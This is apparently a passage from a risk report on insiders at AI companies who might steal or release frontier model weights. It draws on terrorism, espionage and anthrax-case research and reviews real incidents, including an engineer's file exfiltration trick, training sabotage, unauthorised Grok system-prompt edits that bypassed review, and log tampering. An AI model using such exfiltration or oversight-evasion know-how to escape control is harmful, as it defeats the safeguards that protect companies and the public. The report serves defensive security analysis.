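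McCauley and Moskalenko conclude from polls and arrests that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act on them. In polls, at least 5 per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified, which came to about 50,000 adults in each country. Perhaps hundreds had taken part in violence. McCauley and Moskalenko add that people also join violent groups for love, status, revenge or escape and pick up the ideas later, if at all.

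Psychologists have long found a gap between attitudes and behaviour. In one survey, about 45 per cent of college students had had suicidal thoughts, and 5 per cent had attempted suicide. An employee who says in a survey that AI should be free, or even that breaking the law to free it would be justified, is reporting a position in the opinion pyramid, where Critch's estimates also belong.

It is less clear why only a few people with radical views act on them, because studies rarely compare those who acted with those who held the same views and didn't. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a study that compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals from the same countries. Both groups felt excluded and distrusted their governments. The non-violent radicals were more likely to have attended university, had a job and taken part in political protest. The terrorists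 often came from circles where peers pressured each other and violence brought status. AI company employees look much more like the non-violent group, and nothing suggests that any circle of them treats theft as a way to win respect.

McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motivation why so few radicals act. Humam al-Balawi, who killed himself and others in an attack on a CIA base in Afghanistan, had written violent material online for months but did nothing until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. If 99 per cent of radicals never act partly because they lack the chance, the share who act may be higher among employees who already work with the weights, since they have the chance every day.

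People who act alone are the hardest cases for the two-pyramids model, since no group draws them in. McCauley and Moskalenko describe two types. Some are isolated, aggrieved and often depressed, much like the people in Shaw and Sellers's account. Others are normal, sociable and even idealistic, and feel such sympathy for victims of an injustice that they think they must act themselves. McCauley and Moskalenko's example of the second type is Clayton Waagner, who used anthrax threats to shut down abortion clinics across the United States. He decided to act while holding the body of his stillborn granddaughter.

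This contradicts Shaw and Sellers, who write that normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts. Both may be right about most of the people they studied, since sympathetic lone actors are rare. But somebody who broke the law for the sake of an AI system would likely have unusual sympathy for victims. Such a person might show few of the predispositions in the critical path, and their colleagues would probably describe them as kind.

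In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, the latest version of their work, McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) call for more attention to what people think the public believes, because this can encourage or discourage political violence. Inside a company, the relevant public might be a few dozen friends. An employee who believed, even wrongly, that all of them would privately applaud a release would feel less restraint than one who expected them to be appalled.

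### Are engineers different?

AI companies employ many engineers, so research on engineers and extremism seems relevant. In *Engineers of jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog found that a disproportionate share of Islamist radicals had an engineering background. According to Cherif's (2016) review of the book, their samples included 497 violent Islamists from Muslim countries and 344 people born or raised in the West. Almost half of the university-educated militants from Muslim countries had studied engineering, about four times the expected share. Engineers were also present in violent right-wing groups, but nearly absent from left-wing ones.

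In a discussion summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009), Hertog proposed that engineers are over-represented among militants partly because engineering attracts more people who want unambiguous answers, and movements promising a strict and orderly society appeal to them. He rejected the explanation that terrorists recruit engineers to build bombs, because the technology is simple and a group needs only a few people who understand it. Gambetta and Hertog also point to frustration among engineers in Middle Eastern countries, which trained many of them for prestigious careers that failed to appear. In Saudi Arabia, where graduates had good prospects, engineers were not over-represented among militants.

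In the same discussion, Marc Sageman, who studies terrorist networks, objected that engineers did not dominate the groups in Algeria and Morocco. He also argued that waves of terrorism tend to start at universities, so early members are highly educated and the share of engineers falls as a movement matures.

Ketchley and Biggs make a more damaging criticism in *The Educational Contexts of Islamist Activism*. They compared 1,352 Egyptian students arrested after the 2013 coup with all male undergraduates in almost 350 university faculties. The arrested students came disproportionately from faculties that required high grades and a scientific schooling. After Ketchley and Biggs controlled for this, engineering and medicine no longer stood out. They concluded that political activism attracts the academic elite, as it does among Western students, perhaps because such students are more confident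 that they can change things.

The two findings may be compatible, because most of the Egyptian protests were peaceful and Gambetta and Hertog studied violence. They also found that graduates in medicine and science outnumbered engineers in non-violent Islamist groups. AI companies hire both engineers and academic high achievers, so both explanations would apply to their staff to some extent.

This deserves little weight, because almost no engineers join violent groups, and four times a tiny rate is still tiny. The attraction also depends on the ideology. A person who craves order and clear answers might admire a superintelligent ruler but would be unlikely to join a plan to release an AI system with nobody in charge.

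### What the rate of acting does to the answer

The illustration of access, skill and motive was about how many people might be ready to act at one time. Another invented example covers a period of years. Suppose five companies each have 300 staff with access to a frontier model's weights, 5 per cent of those staff hold a belief that could justify a release, and these numbers stay the same for ten years. There would be 75 believers at any time and 750 believer-years in total, where a believer-year is one believer with access for one year.

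If believers make one attempt to release a model per 1,000 believer-years, the expected number of attempts is 0.75. If attempts are rare and independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m), where *m* is the expected number, or about 53 per cent. At one attempt per 100,000 believer-years, the chance is about 0.7 per cent.

| Rate of acting | Chance of at least one attempt if 1% believe | If 5% believe | If 10% believe |
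|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 believer-years | 14% | 53% | 78% |
| 1 per 10,000 | 1.5% | 7% | 14% |
| 1 per 100,000 | 0.15% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The first and last columns roughly match the ends of the range in Critch's 2024 estimate of belief. That tenfold uncertainty matters less than the hundredfold uncertainty about the rate. The table counts attempts, and safeguards would stop some of them.

Neither end of the range is absurd. If 1 per cent of people with radical ideas act on them, and they hold those ideas for ten years on average, the rate is one act per 1,000 believer-years. At that rate, an attempt over ten years is slightly more likely than not among 75 such people with access to the weights.

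Data on spying suggest a much lower figure. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than 1 in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason. At that rate, the chance that any of the 1,500 staff would act is at most 1.5 per cent. If every attempt came from the 75 believers, that would be one act per 50,000 believer-years.

The espionage comparison is based on people who have real access, risk prison and work under rules meant to stop them. But it covers only known spies, and most people with security clearances have no strong belief that would justify betrayal. The terrorism comparison is based on people who do hold a radical belief. It probably overstates the danger, because those radicals had movements, recruiters and an ideology that called for fighting. Successionism does not call for theft, and AI liberation has no organisation that trains people to steal. The true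 rate is probably closer to the espionage figure, though no data on AI companies support that guess.

When the rate of acting is uncertain, a small chance that it is high can account for most of the risk. If someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the rate is one per 1,000 and a 90 per cent chance that it is one per 100,000, the overall chance of an attempt within ten years is about 6 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the higher rate. People who agree about access and belief can still disagree about whether insiders are a serious danger, because that depends on the rate of acting, which nobody has measured.

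Waiting will not soon show how often insiders make such attempts. Even at the high rate, there would be a 47 per cent chance of no attempt in ten years, so a quiet decade would be weak evidence of safety. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one per 1,000 believer-years, researchers would need about 3,000 believer-years without an attempt, or 40 years at these five companies. Showing that it is below one per 100,000 with the same confidence would take 4,000 years. In both cases, researchers would also have to be sure that they had noticed every attempt.

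## Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The US Department of Justice concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for two decades at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) in Maryland. Few other cases show in such detail how a trusted expert might use dangerous material against the public. But Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence, and some scientists, colleagues and politicians have doubted the department's conclusion.

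### Two mailings

Anthrax comes from a soil bacterium whose spores can survive for decades. People catch it by touching the spores or, far more dangerously, by breathing them in. It rarely spreads from person to person.

According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the letters came from a single street mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey. The first letters, postmarked 18 September, went to NBC News and the New York Post. Another probably went to American Media, a publisher in Florida, though nobody found it. Letters postmarked 9 October went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. All four surviving notes had the date of the 11 September attacks and phrases meant to sound as if an Islamist terrorist had written them.

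Robert Stevens, a photo editor at American Media, died on 5 October. Two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut died over the next seven weeks. At least 22 people fell ill, half of them from inhaling spores, and about 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution. A contaminated mail centre in New Jersey stayed shut for more than three years.

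### Seven years of investigation

Scientists soon identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which came from a cow that died in Texas in 1981. USAMRIID had received the original sample, and every other laboratory known to hold the strain had got it from there, directly or indirectly. People who worked with anthrax therefore came under suspicion early.

Suspicion first fell on Steven Hatfill, who had worked at USAMRIID until 1999 and had access to the Ames strain there. He seemed to know how somebody might send anthrax by post, and he had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats it. Many people contacted the FBI about him, and by August 2002 the public knew he was under investigation. But biodefence researchers often wrote scenarios for such attacks as training material, and Hatfill had an infection that explained the antibiotic. The Department of Justice later ruled him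 out, and the government paid him almost $6 million, according to Saathoff (2023), in *Insider Threat Behaviors in the Anthrax Mailings of 2001*.

Investigators looked into 1,040 people, more than 400 of them in depth. They began to concentrate on Ivins in 2007 and searched his house that November. In July 2008 Ivins told a therapy group that he planned to kill co-workers and others who had wronged him, and doctors committed him to hospital. He died by suicide on 29 July, shortly after his release, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

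### Access

The department's case began with a flask of spores labelled RMR-1029. Ivins had combined spores from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, with spores he had grown himself to make the mixture in 1997. He kept the flask in a cold room in his laboratory, and colleagues agreed that nobody there could legitimately use much of the material without his knowledge.

By late November 2001, a technician had let some spores from the letters grow for longer than usual and noticed that a few colonies looked different from the rest. Over the following months, the FBI began gathering samples from the 18 laboratories it knew to have the Ames strain, 15 of them in the United States, and eventually collected 1,070. Meanwhile, scientists looked for the mutations that caused the odd colonies, spent years developing tests for four of them, and ran those tests on the samples. Eight samples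 contained all four mutations, and laboratory records linked all eight to RMR-1029.

That did not identify the sender, because up to 377 people had been given access to the rooms where the flask was, or where Ivins might have kept it, since he made it. Fourteen had access to his own laboratory suite during the weeks of the mailings. Investigators ruled out everyone but Ivins based on entry records, alibis and lack of skill, and they found the hours he worked suspicious.

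| Period in 2001 | Time Ivins spent in the laboratory suite on evenings and weekends |
|---|---|
| January to July | 8 hours 48 minutes in total, or about 1¼ hours a month |
| August | 11 hours 15 minutes |
| September | 31 hours 28 minutes |
| October | 16 hours 13 minutes |
| November | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| December | 3 hours 4 minutes |

On each of the three nights before the first mailing period, Ivins spent more than two hours there alone. He said he had gone in to escape a difficult home life, but he wrote in emails at the time that things at home were improving. His notebooks recorded no experiment that explained the hours, although he had briefly checked on a colleague's mice on several of the nights.

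September's total of 31 hours was 25 times the earlier monthly average, which is hard to dismiss, but the timing of the hours fits the mailings less well than the total suggests. The nights that the Department of Justice lists for September account for less than 12 of those hours, and the rise began in mid-August, before the 11 September attacks, whose date was on the letters. Ivins might have planned a scare in August and adapted it after the attacks, or something else might have been keeping him at work.

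### Skill

The spores sent to the senators were exceptionally pure and concentrated. A microbiologist at Dugway could name only about a dozen researchers who might have been able to make them. Ivins had been producing anthrax spores for over 20 years, and his description of the spores in RMR-1029 was close to his later description of the spores in the letters.

He nevertheless denied that he could make spores of that quality. In early 2002 he told investigators that he had no training in making powders. Yet he was responsible for a lyophilizer, a machine that freeze-dries material. He had ordered it, taken a course on the technique and offered to show a colleague how the machine worked. A guilty man might lie about this, but so might an innocent expert who was afraid of becoming a suspect.

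### Alleged motive

By the summer of 2001, the anthrax vaccine that Ivins had helped to develop was failing its potency tests, and the supply of approved doses was running out. Critics blamed the vaccine for illnesses among veterans of the 1991 Gulf War. His managers were considering moving him to work on a different disease, and one recalled that he objected, saying he was an anthrax researcher. After the letters, regulators quickly approved the vaccine. The Justice Department argued that Ivins had wanted to save his life's work by showing that anthrax was a real threat.

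It also pointed to his personal life. He depended emotionally on two women he had worked with. One had left and the other was looking for a new job. In 2000 he emailed them that he feared he was having delusional thoughts, and he once imagined a newspaper headline about a paranoid man who worked with anthrax. In June 2001 his antidepressant prescription was doubled.

The remaining evidence was circumstantial too. The mailbox stood near an office of Kappa Kappa Gamma, a sorority (a women's student society). Ivins had been obsessed with the sorority since a member turned him down for a date in the 1960s, and he had burgled two of its houses. He also had a habit of driving long distances to post parcels under false names. But investigators found no fingerprints on the envelopes, and the fibres on them matched nothing taken in the searches.

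### The behavioural panel

After Ivins died, the Department of Justice obtained a court order for his psychiatric records and asked Gregory Saathoff, a psychiatrist at the University of Virginia, to review them. Saathoff wanted a panel to study them, and the chief judge of the federal district court in Washington authorised one in 2009. Its nine members were six psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two American Red Cross officials. In March 2011 they published a 285-page report with the most sensitive medical details removed. The full version was still sealed in 2023.

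The panel found that Ivins had a long history of mental illness when the Army hired him in 1980, and that he would have lost his security clearance, and with it his access to anthrax, if officials had known. Several people knew parts of this history.

| What there was to notice | Who knew | What became of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric treatment about a year before his hiring | The psychiatrist, whom Ivins named on a form | Investigators never interviewed her or read her records |
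| Burglaries of sorority houses | His psychiatrists | The Army had his permission to read his records but did not |
| Thoughts of killing people | His therapists, one of whom stopped treating him in 2000 because of them | The same |
| Fear that he was becoming delusional | Two women he had worked with | Nobody acted on it |
| Drinking, and a black eye from a fall, in his last months at work | Many colleagues | They did not report it |

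Ivins left his psychiatric history off the medical forms he filled in every year. But according to Gustavson's *Risky Business*, panel member Ronald Schouten told a seminar that Ivins had put question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorder on his clearance forms, and that nobody asked him what they meant. Nobody read the letters from his therapists either, because they were long and hard to decipher. Until 2009, the military did not require regular reinvestigation of people with clearances. It granted Ivins a clearance in September 2004, three years after the anthrax letters, according to CBS News' *Panel*.

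His colleagues knew a different man, one who juggled at children's parties, played the keyboard in church and wrote comic poems for departing coworkers. Schouten told The Washington Times (2011) that Ivins had an impressive ability to "wall-off" parts of his life. One of the clearest early warnings came from outside USAMRIID. Saathoff recalls that when the FBI appealed to some 40,000 microbiologists for information, only one replied. She was a former colleague whom Ivins had harassed for decades, and he had sent her an odd message predicting a biological attack. Investigators did not focus on him until years later.

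The panel concluded that the attacks "could have been anticipated—and prevented". In *Lessons not learned*, Culp (2013) found this conclusion bold and thought the scientific press had largely ignored it. The conclusion combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the Army should have kept Ivins away from anthrax because of what his records contained. This is persuasive whether or not he sent the letters, since few laboratories would knowingly give anthrax to somebody who had burgled houses and talked of poisoning people. The second is that keeping him away would have stopped the letters, which is true only if he sent them.

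Mental illness is also a poor test of who is dangerous, because nearly everyone who has it is harmless. If people lose their jobs for disclosing treatment, more of them will leave it off the form, as Ivins did. His burglaries, harassment and threats were better reasons to remove him. Saathoff himself stresses recent behaviour, and thinks adults who commit vandalism should not have the highest clearances.

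The panel also credited Ivins's commitment to hospital in 2008 with preventing a mass shooting (Reynolds, 2011, *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*). By then he knew he might soon face murder charges. His threats are good evidence that he was dangerous in 2008, but weaker evidence of what he was like in 2001.

### Doubts about the case

The FBI had asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the science in its investigation while the case was still open. The resulting *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (National Research Council, 2011) concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with RMR-1029 as the source, but the link was weaker than the Department of Justice had stated.

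The committee's main reason was that the same mutation can arise separately in two cultures as bacteria multiply. Another batch of Ames anthrax could therefore have come to resemble RMR-1029 without descending from it, and the committee found that the FBI had not rigorously explored this possibility. The FBI's instructions to laboratories had also been too loose to ensure that they all prepared their samples the same way.

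The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating how expert the sender was, and thought that making the spores could have taken from two or three days to several months. This weakens the argument that only a dozen or so people could have done it, but does not affect the other evidence about Ivins's experience. The committee was not asked to judge the police work or anyone's guilt. Its chair, Alice Gast, told the Associated Press (2011) that the science was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated". The FBI replied that its case also rested on a conventional investigation.

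*Anthrax* (2014), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reached a similar view. The auditors found the genetic tests generally sound, but the FBI had no common standard for them, so each of its four contractors had developed them differently. CBS News' *GAO Says FBI's Anthrax Investigation Was Flawed* (2014) adds that the FBI had not fully understood the conditions that produce the mutations, which the auditors called a "key scientific gap". Judging how likely a coincidental match was would require that knowledge. The auditors took no position on Ivins's guilt.

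Many of Ivins's co-workers doubted that he could have made and mailed the spores. They knew the laboratory well, but they also had reasons to hope the sender was not one of them. In September 2008 Senator Leahy told the FBI director at a hearing that he did not believe Ivins could have acted alone.

The behavioural panel has drawn criticism for its membership and for how the government used its work. Ryan's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable* (2011) reports that Saathoff had been an FBI consultant on the investigation. Including two Red Cross officials also looked odd, because Red Cross documents were part of the evidence about Ivins. Emptywheel's blog post *New Standard for Justice* (2011) objected that the government was using a study meant to prevent future attacks to argue that a dead man was guilty.

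That objection has some force. Saathoff says the judge never asked the panel whether Ivins did it, because investigators had already settled that. Yet NPR reported that the panel wrote that his psychiatric history offered "considerable additional circumstantial evidence". Psychiatrists who already believe a man is a murderer will probably find more warning signs in his records than they otherwise would. But hindsight cannot explain all the warning signs, because the therapist who gave up treating Ivins did so a year before the letters.

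The claim that the sender was an insider is better supported than the claim that it was Ivins. The Academy's committee agreed that the spores were the Ames strain, which the FBI knew to exist in only 18 laboratories. The most likely source is therefore someone who worked in one of those laboratories or got a sample from someone who did. The main unresolved evidence is a set of samples from an overseas site linked to a terrorist group. Some of them showed inconsistent traces of Ames DNA, and the committee wanted scientists to examine the samples more thoroughly.

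### How much of this applies to AI staff

If the Justice Department is right, Ivins got the material, equipment and skill for the attacks through his job, so he needed no accomplice or break-in. People trusted him because he was good at his work. An engineer who maintains the storage for a frontier model's weights may be in a similar position.

Ivins's expertise also made him useful to the investigators. He examined the powder from the letters and told them that it was not the work of an amateur. When the FBI asked laboratories for samples of their anthrax, he supplied samples from his own flask, and the FBI later suspected him of sending a misleading one. An AI company whose model weights leaked would probably also ask for help from the employees who knew its systems best, and for a while some of them would be both witnesses and suspects.

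*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) explains why institutions miss such people. Organisations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite tend to assume traitors work elsewhere, and managers assume a likeable colleague is trustworthy. USAMRIID fits this description, and AI companies, which compete hard for a few gifted researchers, seem likely to have the same weakness. Their employees may also be young and new to each other. They would then lack the decades of familiarity that reassured Ivins's colleagues, but they would also know less about what was normal for each person.

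The case is much less informative about radical conviction. Nothing in the department's account suggests Ivins thought that anthrax should be free or that humanity deserved to die. Saathoff lists his motives as revenge, personal validation, saving his career and recovering from losses. According to the department, the Islamist phrases in the letters were a disguise. A survey of the political or moral opinions of USAMRIID's staff would probably not have picked him out, and Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that no member of the panel believed there is a standard profile of a bioterrorist. His conduct, much of it secret, set him apart, and it fits the critical-path model of personal weaknesses, stress and missed warnings fairly closely.

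Bunn and Sagan describe a better example of a conviction that colleagues ignored. The Army psychiatrist who shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009 had defended suicide bombing to colleagues and supervisors for years, but every formal review of his performance was positive. Removing him would have been slow and troublesome, some officers feared it would look like religious discrimination, and he was about to move to another base. Colleagues of an AI employee who talked about liberating a model might hesitate for similar reasons, and they would usually be right to, since most people who hold such views never act on them.

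The closest parallel to Ivins's alleged motive is an insider who wants to frighten the public into taking a danger seriously. According to the department, he sincerely believed that anthrax was a threat, and his career depended on other people believing it too. Someone whose AI safety project was about to lose its funding could be in the same position, and might find it hard to separate conviction from self-interest. The letters also achieved what their sender is supposed to have wanted. A staged AI incident could backfire once the public learned who was behind it, but investigators took seven years to name Ivins, and the vaccine programme had recovered long before then.

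### A flask and a file

Anthrax grows, so a thief needs only a tiny amount. The Academy's committee concluded that the letter spores did not come straight from the flask RMR-1029, and that anyone who started from it must have grown more. Ivins's records for the flask omitted 14 withdrawals, and about 220 millilitres were missing. Even a careful inventory might not have helped much, because a thief could have taken a drop that nobody would miss. Nobody can grow a model from a fragment of its weights, so a thief has to move terabytes, which a company can watch for. But the stolen copy works perfectly, whereas spores take skill to grow and dry.

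Tracing a stolen model would also be different. Investigators could link one batch of spores to another by the mutations they picked up as they grew. Every copy of a file is identical, so investigators could tell which company a stolen model came from but not which employee took it, unless the company had marked each person's copy, as Mistral did with the model that a customer's employee leaked. Companies can make up for this by recording who opens which files. USAMRIID's entry records showed when Ivins was in the laboratory but not what he did there, whereas a computer system can log both. But an insider who runs that system may be able to alter the logs.

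Anthrax spores and a released AI agent also differ in how they would do harm. The person who posted the letters chose the targets but had no control over the spores after that, and the spores could only drift. They infected people far beyond those targets, but the outbreak ended within a few weeks of the last letter, and antibiotics protected many of those exposed. An AI agent, if it were capable enough, could choose its own targets, copy itself and respond to attempts to stop it. There is no equivalent of antibiotics for such an agent, but it has to run on somebody's computers, and the owners can switch them off. Ivins's case is therefore no guide to how much damage a deliberate release of an AI system would do.

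The case also cannot give a reliable estimate of how often insiders act, because the rate depends on which people and years are counted. If Ivins was guilty, and one counts only the 377 or so people who could have reached the flask over the four years before the letters, the rate is one attack in about 1,500 person-years of access. But that rate is inflated, because those people and years were chosen on account of the attack. If one instead counts the estimated 30,000 people with the means to create new pathogens, over the 25 years since 2001, and assumes no other attack of this kind, the rate is one in 750,000 person-years, 500 times lower. Neither rate measures how often people with radical beliefs act, so what AI companies' own employees have done so far is better evidence about them.

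## What insiders at AI companies have done so far

The best-documented cases of misconduct by AI company staff involve copied files, a sabotaged training run, secret changes to a chatbot's instructions and, allegedly, a hidden microphone. None of these people released an AI system, but the cases show what kinds of access people abuse, what they seem to want from it, and how long their employers take to notice.

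### Google's supercomputer files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account, according to trial evidence described in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files covered Google's custom chips, its networking cards, and the software that joins thousands of processors into a supercomputer for training and running large AI models. The Department does not mention model weights among them.

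Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

According to Ding's original indictment, from March 2024, he avoided notice by pasting material from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. A colleague also scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while Ding was in China. Google's investigators questioned him in December 2023, after he had uploaded more files and about 19 months after the first upload.

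A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyer had argued that he never used, shared or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts, which require an intent to benefit a foreign government, but let the trade secret convictions stand. The judge thought the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

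Former Google engineer Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year for stealing AI trade secrets (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison, so this was a light sentence. Fear of prison is one of the main reasons to expect that few insiders will act on a radical belief, but someone convinced that an AI system is enslaved might accept a year in prison to free it. A court would probably punish the theft of a frontier model's weights more severely. But the US law on stealing trade secrets requires an intent to give someone other than the owner an economic benefit. An employee who released a model so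 that nobody would own it could deny having that intent, and prosecutors might have to rely on other laws.

### Sabotage at ByteDance and changes to Grok

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It denied reports of more than $10 million in damage and said its commercial models were unaffected. In November it sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The outcome of the suit is unclear.

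Chinese press reports suggested the intern was unhappy about how the team shared out its computing power. Anonymous online posts accused him of attending meetings about the unexplained failures and adjusting his code in response. If these unconfirmed accusations are true, he was helping to investigate his own sabotage, as the FBI believes Ivins did after the anthrax letters. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) mentions the intern's case in its discussion of insider threats. The report describes a US intelligence research agency's programme to study hidden backdoors in AI models.

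The cases at xAI involved Grok, a chatbot already in public use. In February 2025 users asked Grok to show its system prompt, the standing instructions a company writes for its chatbot to read before every conversation. They found an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior xAI engineer said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone because they thought it would help, and the company reversed it.

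In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt and bypassed its code review, but it did not name the person or give a motive. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

Changing a prompt is much easier than changing or stealing weights, and much easier to undo. But both incidents show that one employee could alter a widely used AI system's public responses without a second person's approval. The same weakness would help an insider who wanted to start an agent on the company's own machines.

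### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI security team sweeping an executive conference room in San Francisco found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Prosecutors have charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has not been convicted.

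According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the engineer had worked there since July 2025. He was not authorized to attend meetings in the room, where people often discussed unpublished research and the company's dealings with governments. OpenAI determined that the device had been there for about two days, and the company's cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates. Forlini's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026) also reports FBI allegations that he used his spouse's account to ask a chatbot about building and installing recorders and encrypting the recordings, and that he used a workplace tool to find out where executives met.

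Between the discovery and the arrest, OpenAI restricted the engineer's access, put him on leave and took back his equipment. The restrictions may have come after 5 October, when he allegedly entered the room again, looked behind the television, and left a bag containing a second recorder elsewhere in the office. Forlini calls this a continued breakdown in security. It may have been, but OpenAI was coordinating his dismissal with the FBI.

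By mid-October, prosecutors had not alleged a motive or accused any foreign government of directing the engineer (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for three days after his arrest, and prosecutors also described his contacts there when they argued against bail. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, a member of the Saudi royal family had allegedly been recruiting him for a job on a planned AI project. A job offer could explain the ticket, but it would not explain a microphone.

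A magistrate judge ordered the engineer held in October because he might flee, but in November agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that he was to pay half and three long-standing friends were to guarantee the rest. Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026) quotes CNBC's account of the argument over his release. His lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating. They said his personal computer held dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of them about possible trade secrets.

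OpenAI says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, he was collecting executives' statements, which nobody could use to run a model.

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers see a need for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Controls on files alone would not have prevented the alleged bugging, because the complaint describes someone who was not allowed into the meetings and recorded them from inside the building.

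### What the motives have in common

| Case | Access used | Motive | How it came to light | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Confidential files | Founding his own company | Google noticed a later upload | Convicted of stealing trade secrets, appealing |
| Intern, ByteDance, 2024 | Computers for training models | Reportedly a dispute over computing power | Unclear | Dismissed and sued |
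| Employee, xAI, February 2025 | Grok's instructions | Thought the change would help, according to a colleague | Users asked Grok for its instructions | No known charge |
| Unnamed person, xAI, May 2025 | Grok's instructions | Unknown | Users saw strange replies | No known charge |
| Engineer, OpenAI, 2026 | The office | None established; prosecutors cite a Saudi job offer | Security sweep | Charged, not convicted |

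There is no sign in any of these cases that the person wanted AI to be free or to replace humanity. Ding wanted a business and the intern apparently had a grievance. Money and grievance also appear often as motives in the files on American spies and saboteurs. The Yahoo case that Reese and colleagues mention alongside Google's seems similar. Yahoo sued a research scientist in 2022, alleging that he had copied its source code shortly after a competitor offered him a job.

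Opinions about politics and public figures, rather than AI, may have played a part in the Grok changes. The February change protected the company's owner from criticism, so the employee may have wanted to please him, which would fit Herbig's category of ingratiation better than her category of divided loyalties.

Five cases are too few to measure how common a motive is. Even if all five motives were known and none was a conviction about AI, the true share of insider cases motivated by such convictions could still be as high as 45 per cent. At that share, five cases in a row without one would happen about 5 per cent of the time (0.55^5). At least two of the motives are unknown, so the cases rule out even less.

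### Has an employee ever stolen a frontier model?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Neither of the two court cases above changes that, since Ding took technical documents and OpenAI says it has seen no sign that anyone took weights. The closest case is the leak of a Mistral model by a customer's employee, which was theft only if passing on a copy you were allowed to have counts as stealing.

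Yet *AI Security Priorities* ranks insiders among the most significant risks for the theft of model weights, based on how much the weights are worth, possibly billions of dollars, and on RAND's advice to reduce the number of people with access. This is a reasonable way to judge a danger that is new and could be very damaging, but it doesn't show that many employees are tempted to steal weights.

Past offenders may also not have taken model weights because they wanted something else. Someone starting a rival company can learn more from the designs for a supercomputer than from another firm's finished model, which investors would recognise as stolen. Two thousand pages are also much easier to take than a frontier model's weights. But someone who wanted to release an AI system would need the weights and have little use for the documents, so these past cases are weak evidence of how hard the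 weights would be to take.

### Convictions acted on in public

Staff with strong convictions about AI have mostly used lawful means. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Others have resigned, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September 2026, or gone to court, as the former xAI engineer Devin Kim did.

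Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as its systems approached human abilities. He would not sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected refusing to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks without retaliation.

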